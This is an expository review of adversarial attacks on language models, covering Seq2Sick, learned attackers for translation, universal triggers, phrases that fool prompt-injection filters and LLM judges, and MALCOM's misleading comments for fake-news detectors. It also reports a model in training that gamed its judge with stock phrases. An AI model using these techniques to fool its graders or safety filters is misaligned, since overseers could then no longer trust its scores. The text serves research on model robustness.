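Cheng and colleagues claim that the attack mostly preserves the input's meaning, based on a sentiment check. They ran 500 sentences from one of the news collections through an online sentiment classifier before and after the attack, and the label changed for 11 of them (2.2%). This is a poor test for news, because nearly all the facts in a report can change while its tone stays the same.

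Seq2Sick's own examples show that the attack can change the input's meaning so that the target words become partly correct. To get "police arrest" into a summary, the attack changed "north korea is entering its fourth winter" to "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter". The new text is ungrammatical and no longer about Korea. The summariser produced "north police arrest fourth winter of food shortages", which is odd, but the input did now mention detectives and apprehending. In a translation example, the target was "Hund sitzt" ("dog sits"), and the attack replaced "swim trunks jump" with "dog Leon comes", which even a perfect translator would translate using "Hund".

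Cheng and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is higher for text that is less natural by a language model's measure. On the same news collection, perplexity was 102 for the originals, 114 for the first goal, 160 for one keyword and 352 for two. They conclude that the altered sentences keep their syntactic structure, which is plausible for the first goal but not for two keywords, where perplexity more than tripled.

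Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) object to this kind of evaluation in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. They name Seq2Sick among the attacks that do not address whether the source text keeps its meaning. They argue that an attack should preserve the meaning of the input and destroy the meaning of the output. To test this, they add the similarity between the original and altered inputs to the relative drop in output quality. If the sum exceeds 100%, the attack has damaged the output more than the input. For a keyword attack, they would also check that neither the keyword nor its translation has been added to the source, and the "dog" example fails that check.

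The similarity score matters. Against human ratings of French sentences, BLEU had a correlation of only 0.415, while chrF, which compares short runs of characters, reached 0.586. Michel and colleagues therefore used chrF to test their own gradient attack, which replaced three words per sentence. These are the results for a recurrent French-to-English translator:

| Allowed replacements | Input similarity | Drop in output quality | Sum |
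|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 74.3% | 25.6% | 99.9% |
| Ten nearest words in the embedding | 77.6% | 15.2% | 92.8% |
| Misspellings made by swapping letters | 86.6% | 23.6% | 110.2% |

Only the misspellings passed consistently across all the languages and models Michel and colleagues tried. chrF is somewhat biased towards misspellings, because a misspelled word keeps most of its characters and a synonym may keep none. Still, one of the ten nearest words to "pourquoi" ("why") in the embedding was "interrogez" ("interrogate"), so closeness in an embedding only weakly guarantees similar meaning, and Seq2Sick does nothing else to preserve the meaning of a replaced word. Michel and colleagues did not run Seq2Sick itself, so their results don't measure its performance.

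Summarisers can also fail on inputs that look unchanged to a reader. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) gives an example where a Cyrillic lookalike replaces the "n" in "silicon", and the summary drops the lead sentence, which reported a new silicon nanowire design. This is a single example, but it fits the definition of an adversarial example much better than "north detectives" does.

### Why Seq2Sick is a search

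Seq2Sick alters one text at a time by fitting $\delta$, a list of changes with one entry for each word of that text. The list for a report about North Korea is no use on a sentence about two men at a beach, which needs a new list and a new run of gradient descent. Under Le and colleagues' definition, a learned attack must work on unseen inputs, so Seq2Sick is instance-based, like HotFlip.

Le and colleagues list Seq2Sick as learned without giving a reason. The wording of the original paper may have misled them, though this is conjecture. Cheng and colleagues write that their framework "aims to learn an input sequence" close to the original, where "learn" means "find by optimisation". *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2019) uses the word in the same way when it describes Seq2Sick as "continuous perturbation learning".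 Seq2Sick is also easy to confuse with training a neural network because both use gradient descent. Unlike training, however, Seq2Sick produces only the altered text and no model that can be reused on the next input.

### Attackers of translation systems that do learn

Zou and colleagues built an attack that belongs on the 2020 list in place of Seq2Sick. Their attacker is a neural network that goes through a source sentence from left to right, keeping or replacing each word. Replacements come from up to 12 words whose vectors are near the original word's in the victim model's embedding. The network is trained by reinforcement learning, which makes edits that lead to a high reward more likely. The main reward, given at the end of the sentence, is the relative fall in the translation's BLEU score against human reference translations.

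This reward alone would favour edits that wreck the meaning of the source. Zou and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the discriminator, to detect whether an altered source still matches the reference translation. The attacker gets a small reward for each step that passes the discriminator, and no further rewards for a sentence once the discriminator rejects it. Training alternated between the two networks and took about 30 hours on one graphics card. After that, the attacker edits any new sentence in a single pass, without querying the victim or needing a reference translation.

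Zou and colleagues compared it with the gradient search of Michel and colleagues on Chinese-to-English translation. People rated how well the altered source text kept its meaning, from 0 to 5. BLEU here runs from 0 to 100.

| Victim and attack | BLEU after attack | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer reading whole words (41.16 before attack): trained attacker | 33.72 | 3.73 |
| Same victim: search, 20% of words | 33.46 | 3.23 |
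| Transformer reading word pieces (44.06 before attack): trained attacker | 35.48 | 3.79 |
| Same victim: search, 20% of word pieces | 35.52 | 3.88 |

Against the first victim model, the trained attacker did as much damage while preserving more of the meaning. Against the second, the two were about even, although the search had the advantage of a reference translation for every sentence it attacked. A rating just below 4 means the sources stayed close to "essentially equal" in meaning, though they were sometimes unnatural. In one example, the attacker changed a suffix in the Chinese word for "perpetrator" to another with the same meaning, and the translator wrote that the authorities had detained "the victim".

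The trained attackers also worked on an architecture they had not trained against. In Chinese-to-English translation, an attacker trained against a transformer cut a recurrent network's BLEU by 8.76 points, compared with 9.32 for one trained against that network. In English-to-German translation, the transformer-trained attacker cut the recurrent network's BLEU by 8.18 points, compared with 4.08 for the other. Part of that gap probably comes from heavier editing, since the transformer-trained attacker also changed more of the text when each attacked the model it was trained against.

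Two projects from 2026 show the contrast between search and learning clearly, because both rewrite English text to make it harder to translate. Both aim to build tougher tests for translation systems, which now score very well on the standard ones. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate search for each text. The search keeps 50 candidates and uses gradients to choose word swaps that lower the score of a difficulty estimator, a model that predicts translation quality from the source alone. A second round of swaps then makes the text more fluent. An automatic quality score fell from 0.93 to 0.82, averaged over three translators and five languages.

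The search does not preserve meaning, because nothing constrains it to. One text began as "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" and ended as "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today." The result is not an adversarial example in the usual sense, but it could still be used in a test set, where a sentence only needs a correct translation of its own. The rewritten texts were also less fluent, and people rated their grammar at 2.4 out of 5, down from 4.0 for the originals. Producing two sets of 350 texts took about 204 GPU hours, or about 17 minutes per text.

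Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, train a generator instead. They start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available language model, and have it write several versions of each sentence. Two translators turn each version into Italian, and another model estimates the quality of the results. The version's reward $r_i$ rises as this estimate falls, with further terms for grammar, length and similarity to the original. GRPO, the training method, compares each reward with the others for the same sentence:

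$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average reward of all versions of that sentence, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those rewards. Training makes versions with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. The trained model then rewrites any new sentence directly.

On texts it had never seen, the generator cut average translation quality from 0.74 to 0.54. The same language model without this training, given the same instruction to make the text hard to translate, left quality at 0.76, so the effect came from the feedback during training, not from the ability to reword a sentence. The effect also carried over to German, which was not used in training. People rated the German translations 41 out of 100, down from 57, while the grammar of the English barely changed. We can't tell from these scores whether the generator beats the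 search of Kalikman and colleagues, because the two projects used different texts, languages and quality measures.

Zogaj and colleagues did not ask people whether the rewrites kept the original meaning, and some clearly did not. One changed an attempt "to flog poshness to the little people" into a "shot at slumming it with the common folk". All rewrites with a similarity score above 0.70 get the same similarity reward. An earlier version that gave closer matches a higher reward led the model to make only minimal edits, and training broke down sooner.

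Training for too long broke the generator. It reused whatever phrases had earned high rewards, and after 3,000 steps it rewrote a sentence about Guinness as "high-five" over and over. That output scored as very hard to translate, so the generator was still improving by its main reward. Zogaj and colleagues used the model from step 2,000, before its varied rewrites collapsed into one phrase for every input.

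## How can one fixed phrase fool a classifier on unseen inputs?

In 2019, Wallace and colleagues introduced the universal trigger, which pushes the victim model towards a target label chosen by the attacker. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) lists two other groups that found universal attacks on text classifiers in 2019. One of them added the same small vector to the embedding of every word, and the result need not correspond to any real text. A trigger, by contrast, consists of actual words, so anyone can paste it into an input.

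### The objective and the loop

Let $t$ be the phrase, $t \oplus x$ the text $x$ with the phrase in front, and $f_L$ the probability that the victim gives to the target label $L$. For a batch $B$ of texts whose correct label is not $L$, the attacker solves:

$$\min_{t}\; -\sum_{x_i \in B} \log f_L(t \oplus x_i)$$

The logarithm gives the most weight to reviews on which the phrase does not yet fool the classifier. Raising the target probability from 0.05 to 0.10 on one review lowers the sum as much as raising it from 0.5 to 1 on another. This favours a phrase that works on most reviews over one that works perfectly on a few.

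The search for the phrase is a loop:

1. Start with a neutral phrase such as "the the the" and put it in front of every text in the batch.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at each position of the phrase, averaged over the batch.
3. Use the gradient to rank every word in the vocabulary as a replacement at each position.
4. Go through the positions from left to right, test the top-ranked words on the batch, and keep the phrase or phrases with the lowest loss.
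5. Repeat with new batches until the loss stops falling.

The ranking uses HotFlip's estimate of each swap's effect, but with the gradient averaged across texts. Averaging makes sense because the phrase is the same in every text. It would be useless for the reviews' own words, since the third word of one review has nothing to do with the third word of another.

For sentiment, Wallace and colleagues tested the 20 best-ranked words at each position. A three-word phrase therefore needs 60 tests per batch, while a vocabulary of 10,000 words would allow about 30,000 single-word replacements. Testing several candidates worked much better than trusting the top-ranked one, which suggests that the estimate is rough. Keeping several phrases at once, as beam search does, made little or no difference for classifiers but helped considerably in reading comprehension. Restarts from different phrases ended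 with similar losses, so a victim model has many effective triggers. (DARCY, the defence of Le and colleagues, plants extra ones as bait.)

### How much damage did the first triggers do?

Wallace and colleagues fitted triggers on one part of each dataset and tested them on another. For sentiment, they attacked a recurrent network that classifies film reviews. They banned sentiment words from the trigger, because putting "amazing" in front of a bad review would partly change its meaning.

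They also attacked textual entailment models, using the SNLI dataset. These models read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Here the trigger was a single word placed before the second sentence. The table gives the share of correct answers, and the entailment figures are for one of the two models that supplied the gradients.

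| Inputs | Trigger | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | zoning tapping fiennes | 86.2% | 29.1% |
| Negative reviews | comedy comedy blutarsky | 86.6% | 23.6% |
| Entailment pairs | nobody | 89.5% | 0.03% |
| Neutral pairs | nobody | 84.6% | 0.5% |
| Contradiction pairs | joyously | 86.3% | 73.3% |

Longer triggers did more damage. On positive reviews, one word left accuracy at 46% and ten words at 13%.

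A reader could take "nobody" in front of a sentence as a clumsy negation, which would change the correct label, so the "nobody" result may overstate how often the model was fooled. That objection doesn't apply to "championship", which left the same model right on only 0.8% of entailment pairs.

In reading comprehension, a model answers a question by selecting words from a paragraph. The attackers fixed a false answer, such as "january 2014" for all "when" questions, and fitted the words around it. When this text was placed before the paragraph, the victim model gave exactly the false answer to 44.0% of "when" questions, 46.7% of "where" questions, 48.3% of "who" questions and 31.6% of "why" questions. The paper's abstract gives 72% for "why" questions, but that figure comes from a shortened trigger used on a different model. Replacing the false answer with another often worked as well or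 better. When "los angeles" replaced "new york", the success rate on "where" questions rose to 49.2%.

The last model attacked was the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that continues a given text. The attackers fitted a trigger of six word pieces to make a set of racist sentences more probable. Given only the trigger, with no user text after it, the model produced an explicitly racist statement in 63 of 100 continuations, compared with 2 of 100 when given only the trigger's most charged word. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how reliably the trigger works on arbitrary inputs, though Wallace and colleagues print a few examples with user text.

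### Why a phrase that works on one set works on the next

A short phrase has little room to overfit. Three words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow $10^{12}$ phrases, which is a small number by the standards of statistical learning. For a set of $T$ possible phrases and $n$ independently drawn texts, a standard bound holds for all phrases at once with probability $1-\delta$:

$$\text{accuracy on new texts} \;\le\; \text{accuracy on fitted texts} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(T/\delta)}{2n}}$$

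With about 436 reviews and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term is 0.19. A trigger that cuts accuracy to 20% on the reviews used for fitting should therefore keep accuracy at or below 39% on new reviews from the same source.

The actual gap between reviews used for fitting and new ones is much smaller. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) reran the original method on film reviews, fitting three-word triggers on 872 reviews of both labels. Accuracy on positive reviews fell to 20.3% for those used in fitting and 18.9% for new ones. On negative reviews, it fell to 10.5% and 9.1%.

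Fitting the trigger still means searching over words, as HotFlip does, but the search covers a whole dataset at once. A new input then requires no further computation, so the trigger counts as a learned attack.

### Words that give the label away

The bound explains why a good trigger keeps working, but not why a good trigger exists. For entailment, Wallace and colleagues trace the cause to dataset artefacts, which are accidental patterns in the training data that predict the label. They measured how strongly each word goes with each label by pointwise mutual information:

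$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

PMI is zero when the word and the label are unrelated. In an invented example where a third of all pairs are contradictions but 90% of the pairs containing a certain word are, the ratio is 2.7 and the PMI is about 1. The researchers added 100 to the counts to keep rare words from dominating the ranking.

"Nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction of any word in the dataset. The ten trigger words that push the model towards contradiction, among them "sleeping", "cats" and "aliens", all ranked in the top 3%. In a more convincing reverse test, Wallace and colleagues took high-PMI words straight from the training data, without any search, and put them in front of entailment pairs. One model's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 2.3% with "no", 1.5% with "tv" and 3.8% with "naked", which suggests that an attacker who can count words in the training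 data has little need for the gradient.

On the entailment task, random phrases do almost as well as those found by the gradient method. Song and colleagues drew 256 random word sequences and kept the one that lowered accuracy most. With five-word sequences, this cut accuracy to 0% on entailment pairs and 3.5% on neutral pairs. On film reviews, the best random five-word phrase left 47.2% of positive and 23.9% of negative reviews correctly classified, while the gradient method left 10.7% and 5.3%. Near-zero accuracy on entailment therefore reflects the dataset more than the strength of the attack, and film reviews test the method better.

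Triggers were not very effective at changing the label models gave to contradiction pairs. On average, the five best words lowered accuracy by only 8 and 18 percentage points on the two attacked models. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models tend to predict "entailment" when the two sentences share many words. A generator that reads the input could exploit this tendency by repeating words from it, but a fixed phrase can't because the words to repeat are different for every pair.

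In reading comprehension, artefacts explain only part of the effect. "Because" is the word most typical of the text just before answers to "why" questions, and it duly appears in the trigger. But Wallace and colleagues also built phrases purely from words that typically surround such answers, and these did much worse than fitted triggers:

| Question | False answer alone | With typical neighbouring words | Fitted trigger |
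|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Who | 13.8% | 25.5% | 48.3% |
| When | 28.6% | 29.1% | 44.0% |
| Where | 16.9% | 19.9% | 46.7% |

In another experiment, the attackers cut every question down to its question word, so that "when was the battle?" became "when?". The triggers then succeeded on 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96% of "why" questions. The model evidently selects text that fits the question type, and the trigger fits it very well. The rest of the question gives the model some protection, but often not enough to stop the attack.

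### Making the phrase sound natural

A simple frequency check would flag "zoning tapping fiennes" because its words occur on average 14 times in the training data, compared with 6,700 times for words in ordinary reviews.

Song and colleagues looked for less conspicuous triggers by searching only among phrases that a text-writing network produces. The network, trained on ordinary English without reference to the victim, turns a list of random numbers into a short phrase. The attack adjusts the numbers along the gradient of the victim's loss but keeps them within a fixed distance of their starting point, because the network writes gibberish when its input is too unusual. After 256 such runs, the attackers choose one fixed phrase, as in the original method, by a weighted sum of the victim's accuracy and GPT-2's loss, which is lower for more natural text.

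The table shows how many film reviews the victim still classified correctly. Both methods drew on the same vocabulary, again without sentiment words.

| Trigger length | Positive reviews: original method | Positive: natural | Negative reviews: original method | Negative: natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 89.0% | 89.0% | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| 3 words | 18.9% | 43.0% | 9.1% | 20.0% |
| 5 words | 10.7% | 25.9% | 5.3% | 17.1% |
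| 8 words | 15.5% | 27.0% | 2.9% | 8.6% |

In most cases, classifiers still labeled roughly two to three times as many reviews correctly with the natural triggers as with the original ones. One natural trigger, "combined energy efficiency", would hardly look suspicious by itself. Others, such as "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents", are natural only in comparison with the original triggers. Raters who saw the triggers alone preferred the natural one 78% of the time. When they saw complete texts, they judged 44% of those with natural triggers to be natural, compared with 23% of those with original triggers and 83% of real texts.

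It isn't clear that naturalness itself makes an attack less successful. Among the 256 candidates for one attack, GPT-2's loss and the victim's accuracy were almost uncorrelated (−0.08). But all 256 came from the same network and were fairly natural, so this result may not hold across the full range from English to gibberish.

Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, appear to avoid the trade-off. They kept the original loop but allowed only common grammatical patterns, such as adverb-adjective-noun, and penalised phrases to which GPT-2 assigns low probability. They report accuracies as low as 4% on positive reviews and 12% on negative ones. However, they allowed sentiment words, and one of their triggers is "irredeemably disgusting garbage". A person might well agree that adding this to the start of a review makes it more negative. Even "bad bad bad" cut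 their classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 38%, so these results can't be compared with those of Song and colleagues.

### Fixed phrases against filters and model judges

The method still works on newer classifiers. *TROPT* (2026) describes a trigger for a classifier that screens messages for prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text to hijack a language model. The attackers fitted one phrase on 50 such messages, averaging the loss over small batches as in 2019, and tested it on 1,953 others.

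Universal phrases also affect language models used as judges, which grade essays, compare chatbots or score answers during the training of other models. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) built a phrase that raises the grade of any text it follows. They added one word at a time, trying every word in the vocabulary and keeping the one that raised the average score most. This greedy search worked better than a gradient-based one. For summaries, they used only 40 texts and a small surrogate judge, yet the phrase also pushed larger judges towards the maximum grade. Judges that compared two texts were much harder to fool than judges that graded one text at a time, but they can still be fooled. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) cites work in which a model wins many comparisons by giving the same irrelevant response to every question.

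Some phrases that fool a model can be found without an optimiser, as "tv" and "naked" were in the entailment data. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when a model in training stopped solving problems and wrote only stock opening phrases, which its judge kept marking as correct. They then tested ten hand-picked responses, including single punctuation marks, on judges that also had the reference answer. Averaged over the responses and five datasets, GPT-4o marked 14.6% of these empty answers as correct, and the open model Qwen2.5-72B marked 66.8% as correct.

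*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) automated the search for such phrases. It had each judge generate text to which the judge assigns high probability where an answer should be, then kept the strings that changed the judge's verdict from "no" to "yes". When these strings replaced the answer, the judge accepted at least one of them on more than 90% of questions in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. That measure assumes an attacker who can try the whole pool, which held 936 strings in one case, and so searches again for each question. The median success rate of a single string was 30.3%. Appending strings to a real but wrong answer, which is closer to practice, succeeded 58.1% of the time against the most vulnerable judge and at most 27.5% against the others.

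## How does MALCOM learn to write comments that mislead fake-news detectors?

Some fake-news detectors use the comments under an article as well as its text, because readers' reactions help to predict whether a story is false. An attacker who can't edit the article can still post a comment. In *MALCOM*, Le, Wang and Lee (2020) trained a generator to write comments that mislead these detectors. They point out that anyone can open an account and post, and that slang and sloppy grammar are less suspicious in a comment than in a headline.

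The attacker may want to pass off fake news as real or to discredit real news. In one example, a detector correctly labels a 2018 story from *The Guardian* as real, but labels it fake once the comment "he's a conservative from a few months ago" appears below it.

Adding a comment doesn't change whether the story is true, so the attack avoids Seq2Sick's problem, where changing the input can also change the correct answer. However, the detector uses comments as evidence, so even an innocent comment will sometimes change its answer. The attack's success rate therefore means little without knowing how often ordinary comments have the same effect.

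### Four things to learn at once

The generator is a recurrent network that writes a comment $c^*$ one word at a time. Each word depends on the article $x$, the words so far and a list of random numbers $z$, which lets the network write different comments for the same article:

$$p(c^* \mid x, z) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(c^*_t \mid c^*_1, \dots, c^*_{t-1}, x, z)$$

Its training combines four losses. The first teaches it to imitate real comments. For each article $x_i$ with a real comment $c_i$, training raises the probability of every word in the comment, given the article and the real words before it:

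$$L_{\text{imitation}} = -\sum_{i} \log p(c_i \mid x_i)$$

The second loss improves the style. A second network, the discriminator $D$, learns to tell generated comments from real ones, and gives higher scores to those that look machine-made. With $\sigma$ for the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the generator's loss, averaged over pairs of a real comment $c$ and a generated one $c^*$, is:

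$$L_{\text{style}} = -\log \sigma\big(D(c) - D(c^*)\big)$$

The discriminator minimises the same expression with the two scores swapped. This is a relativistic GAN loss. A GAN (generative adversarial network) trains a generator and a discriminator against each other, and "relativistic" means that the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. In an invented example where the real comment scores 1, the generator's loss is 2.13 if the generated comment scores 3, 0.69 if it also scores 1, and 0.31 if it scores 0 and so looks more human than the real one.

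The third loss, maximum mean discrepancy, keeps comments close to the headlines $h$. It uses a kernel $k$, a similarity score that is 1 for identical texts and approaches 0 for very different ones:

$$L_{\text{topic}} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,k(h, h') + \mathbb{E}\,k(c^*, c^{*\prime}) - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(h, c^*)}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The first term, the similarity among headlines, is fixed. The second is high when the generator keeps writing the same comment, so the loss discourages repetition. The third rewards comments that resemble headlines and, as Le, Wang and Lee write it, pairs each comment with the headline of its own article. Without this pairing, the loss could be low for comments that resemble the headlines as a group, even if every comment were under the wrong article.

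The fourth loss makes the comment an attack. Let $f(x, C)$ be the detector's probability that article $x$ with comments $C$ is fake. To make the detector answer "real", the generator minimises this, averaged over the training articles:

$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log\big(1 - f(x,\, C \cup \{c^*\})\big)$$

To make it answer "fake", the attacker replaces $1 - f$ with $f$. In a white-box attack, $f$ is the victim model itself; otherwise it is a surrogate. The full objective adds the four losses with equal weight:

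$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{imitation}} + L_{\text{style}} + L_{\text{topic}} + L_{\text{attack}}$$

The generator first trains only on imitation, and the attacker also trains the detector $f$ if necessary. Each later round updates the generator for style, then topic, then the attack, until the losses converge.

### Passing a gradient through a choice of words

The last three losses score a finished comment, but the generator produces probabilities and then draws a word from them. A tiny change in the probabilities usually leaves the drawn word the same and occasionally replaces it with a different one, so these losses provide no gradient for training the generator. Seq2Sick handles a related difficulty by moving word vectors and then mapping them back to real words, while MALCOM uses the Gumbel-softmax trick.

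The trick adds a random number $g_j$, from a particular distribution, to the logarithm of each word's probability $p_j$. Choosing the word with the highest total is exactly equivalent to drawing a word at random with the original probabilities. The trick then replaces this hard choice with weights:

$$w_j = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((\log p_k + g_k)/\tau\big)}$$

Suppose three words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the random numbers are 0.2, 1.1 and −0.3. With the temperature $\tau$ at 1, the weights are 37%, 54% and 9%. At a temperature of 0.1, they are 2%, 98% and almost zero, which is close to choosing the second word. The weights change smoothly with the probabilities, so gradients can flow from the detector back to the generator. But the detector receives blends of words during training, whereas a posted comment has to consist of real words.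 According to Le, Wang and Lee, the temperature also lets the attacker trade variety for quality of writing.

For a new article, the attacker generates several comments from different sets of random numbers and posts the one whose topic best matches the headline. MALCOM still belongs with the attacks that learn a reusable generator, because its generator is trained on the detector's loss and can then write complete comments without querying the detector. Choosing which comment to post requires no queries either.

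### How well did it work?

Le, Wang and Lee used two datasets. GossipCop contains 4,792 articles from a fact-checking site, with 116,308 comments from Twitter. PHEME contains 5,476 rumours and true stories about nine breaking news events, with 52,612 comments. PHEME lacks the articles' full text, so the detectors used the headlines instead. Le, Wang and Lee trained both the generator and the detectors on nine tenths of each dataset and tested them on the remaining tenth.

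The white-box attack targeted a recurrent network. In the main test, the articles had no comments yet, and the attacker wanted the detector to label them "real". The rival attacks can't write a comment from nothing, so each started from an existing comment that a method called CopyCat copied from a related training article labeled "real". The examples below are for an article headlined "why hollywood won't cast renee zellweger anymore", and the success rates are averages over three runs.

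| Attack | Example comment | GossipCop | PHEME |
|---|---|---|---|
| CopyCat alone | her dad gave her a great smile | 49.7% | 78.4% |
| TextBugger | her dad ga ve her a great smile | 74.9% | 97.5% |
| HotFlip | her dad got her a great smile | 80.3% | 95.8% |
| Universal trigger | edit season edit her dad gave her a great smile | 92.9% | 95.1% |
| MALCOM | why do we need to ruin this season | 98.1% | 96.6% |

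MALCOM had a clear lead on GossipCop, but TextBugger did better on PHEME by 0.9 percentage points. The PHEME test set has about 550 articles, so that gap is at most five articles. When the goal was to make real news look fake, MALCOM succeeded about 92% of the time on GossipCop and 95% on PHEME.

When Le, Wang and Lee trained the generator without the attack loss, its harmless comments still counted as successful attacks on 43.4% of GossipCop articles. A similar generator, trained without the style and topic losses as well, scored 51.9% on PHEME. The attack loss therefore still has a large effect, accounting for roughly 55 points of MALCOM's success rate on GossipCop and 45 on PHEME.

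The detector under attack was also weak. Without an attack, it classified 70% of GossipCop articles and 71% of PHEME articles correctly, while labelling every article "real" would have been right about 60% and 64% of the time. Pushing such a detector towards "real", the more common label, is easier than the success rates suggest.

### The search attacks had much less freedom

TextBugger and HotFlip could each change only one word of the copied comment. Comments had at most 20 words and TextBugger tries five edits per word, so it had at most about 100 possible comments to choose from. MALCOM could write any comment, so it had far more options.

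To keep the trigger relevant, Le, Wang and Lee chose its words from the 30 most typical of the article's topic. This left 27,000 possible three-word phrases instead of the usual $10^{12}$ or so, but the trigger still reached 92.9% on GossipCop.

The comparison favoured the rivals in one respect, because they started from copied comments with the right label. Across white-box and black-box tests together, attacks that started from such a comment succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 75% for those that started from the article's title and 78% for those that started from one of its existing comments.

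Le, Wang and Lee attribute the consistent results of MALCOM and the trigger to learning from many articles at once. This may be part of the reason, since the two learned attacks came first and second on GossipCop. But they could also change more text, which would explain the same ranking. The trigger added whole words and MALCOM wrote whole comments, while the searches made one small edit. A fair comparison would test MALCOM against a search that writes an entire comment for each article and uses the detector to improve it, but the experiment did not include one. On PHEME, TextBugger needed only about a hundred options to match MALCOM.

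MALCOM's advantage may be larger once an article has comments of its own. On GossipCop articles with up to 20 existing comments, it kept its success rate at 80% or more by adding 40% as many malicious comments as there were real ones. The trigger, the next best attack, needed as many malicious comments as real ones. (MALCOM's comments also fooled detectors that it had not trained against, a matter of transfer.)

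### What happens without the style module?

Le, Wang and Lee call the discriminator and the topic loss together the style module. Removing it leaves the imitation and attack losses. They measured writing quality by BLEU overlap with held-out human comments, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ablation in *MALCOM* gives these results:

| Version | GossipCop: success | Quality | PHEME: success | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
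| Full MALCOM | 98.1% | 0.759 | 96.6% | 0.776 |
| Without the style module | 98.6% | 0.740 | 100.0% | 0.517 |

As expected, the attack succeeded more often without the style module, because the generator was no longer trained on losses that pull it away from the most effective comments. Comment quality fell sharply on PHEME but hardly at all on GossipCop.

BLEU is a poor measure of comment quality. Real comments copied from the training data scored only 0.650 on GossipCop, well below MALCOM's 0.759. Le, Wang and Lee explain that people use a more varied vocabulary, which produces fewer matches. A generator that sticks to common phrases will therefore score higher than the people it imitates. Their measure of topical relevance also fell without the style module, from 0.730 to 0.659 on GossipCop and from 0.812 to 0.732 on PHEME. These values are somewhat uncertain because Le, Wang and Lee treat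 higher scores as better, but their printed formula is one minus a similarity, which would give lower scores to comments on the right topic. The formula is probably a misprint.

A generator trained only to attack soon suffered mode collapse, writing the same few words over and over. The translation generator of Zogaj and colleagues also collapsed, repeating "high-five". A collapsed generator that writes much the same thing under every article is close to a universal trigger, but it takes far more work to train. The attack-only generator's near-perfect success suggests that basing comments on the article does little to help them fool this detector. It does make them look relevant, which matters when a platform filters out misspelled or irrelevant comments.

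### Could people spot the comments?

Le, Wang and Lee recruited more than 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and showed them comments on 187 articles from the PHEME test set. They discarded answers given in under 30 seconds. Random guessing would be correct half the time on each task.

| Task | Responses | Accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a machine-written comment as such | 46 | 0.61 | 0.068 |
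| Recognise a human comment as such | 56 | 0.58 | 0.111 |
| Pick the machine-written comment from a pair | 120 | 0.54 | 0.181 |

Each p-value is the probability of doing at least this well by guessing. None is below the customary 0.05, so Le, Wang and Lee could not reject the hypothesis that people were guessing. They conclude that telling the comments apart is very challenging, but acknowledge that MALCOM is "not perfectly stealthy".

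A test that fails to rule out guessing is weak evidence that people were guessing, because a small study can easily miss a real ability. On the first task, 28 of 46 answers were correct. One more correct answer would have brought the p-value below 0.05 by the same test. A 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy runs from about 47% to 75%, so the result is compatible with both guessing and catching three quarters of the comments. If people's true accuracy were 60%, a study with 46 responses would detect it only about four times in ten.

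All three accuracies are also above one half. The first two tasks both ask people to judge single comments, and together their accuracy is about 59% over 102 responses. If the responses were independent, guessing would do that well only about 3% of the time. Combining the tasks after seeing the results is not a proper test, but it suggests that people had a slight ability to spot the comments. Showing that any such ability is negligible would require deciding in advance what accuracy is too small to matter, say 55%, and collecting enough responses to rule out anything higher, which would take well over a thousand.

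Le, Wang and Lee also trained a simple classifier on 91 features of word use, and it separated MALCOM's comments from human ones with 68% accuracy. A later project reported 99% accuracy for synthetic comments.

### Real comments, chosen with care

That project used no generator. In 2024, Koren, Underwood and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fake News Detectors to Adversarial Attacks*, attacked detectors with comments that real people had written about other articles. CopyCat also reuses real comments, but picks its comment more or less at random. Koren and colleagues first measured each comment's influence, which is how much the detector's confidence that an article is fake changes when that comment is the only one present. To promote a fake story, they used the comments from real stories that had most lowered this confidence.

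Koren and colleagues tried comments on the same topic as the target article and generic comments that would fit almost any article. With a single comment added, both kinds matched or beat MALCOM in nearly all their tests. The targeted detectors included dEFEND, which is designed to read comments, and RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model trained to detect fake news. Part of the advantage may come from having several candidate comments for each article, which they chose to do partly to raise the chance of success.

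This result weakens the case for training a generator, at least on these detectors, but not the broader case for learning something reusable, because the attacker measures influence once on a pool of comments and then reuses the best ones on new articles. An influential generic comment is much like a universal trigger, except that it is a sentence a person wrote.

### Comments written by large language models

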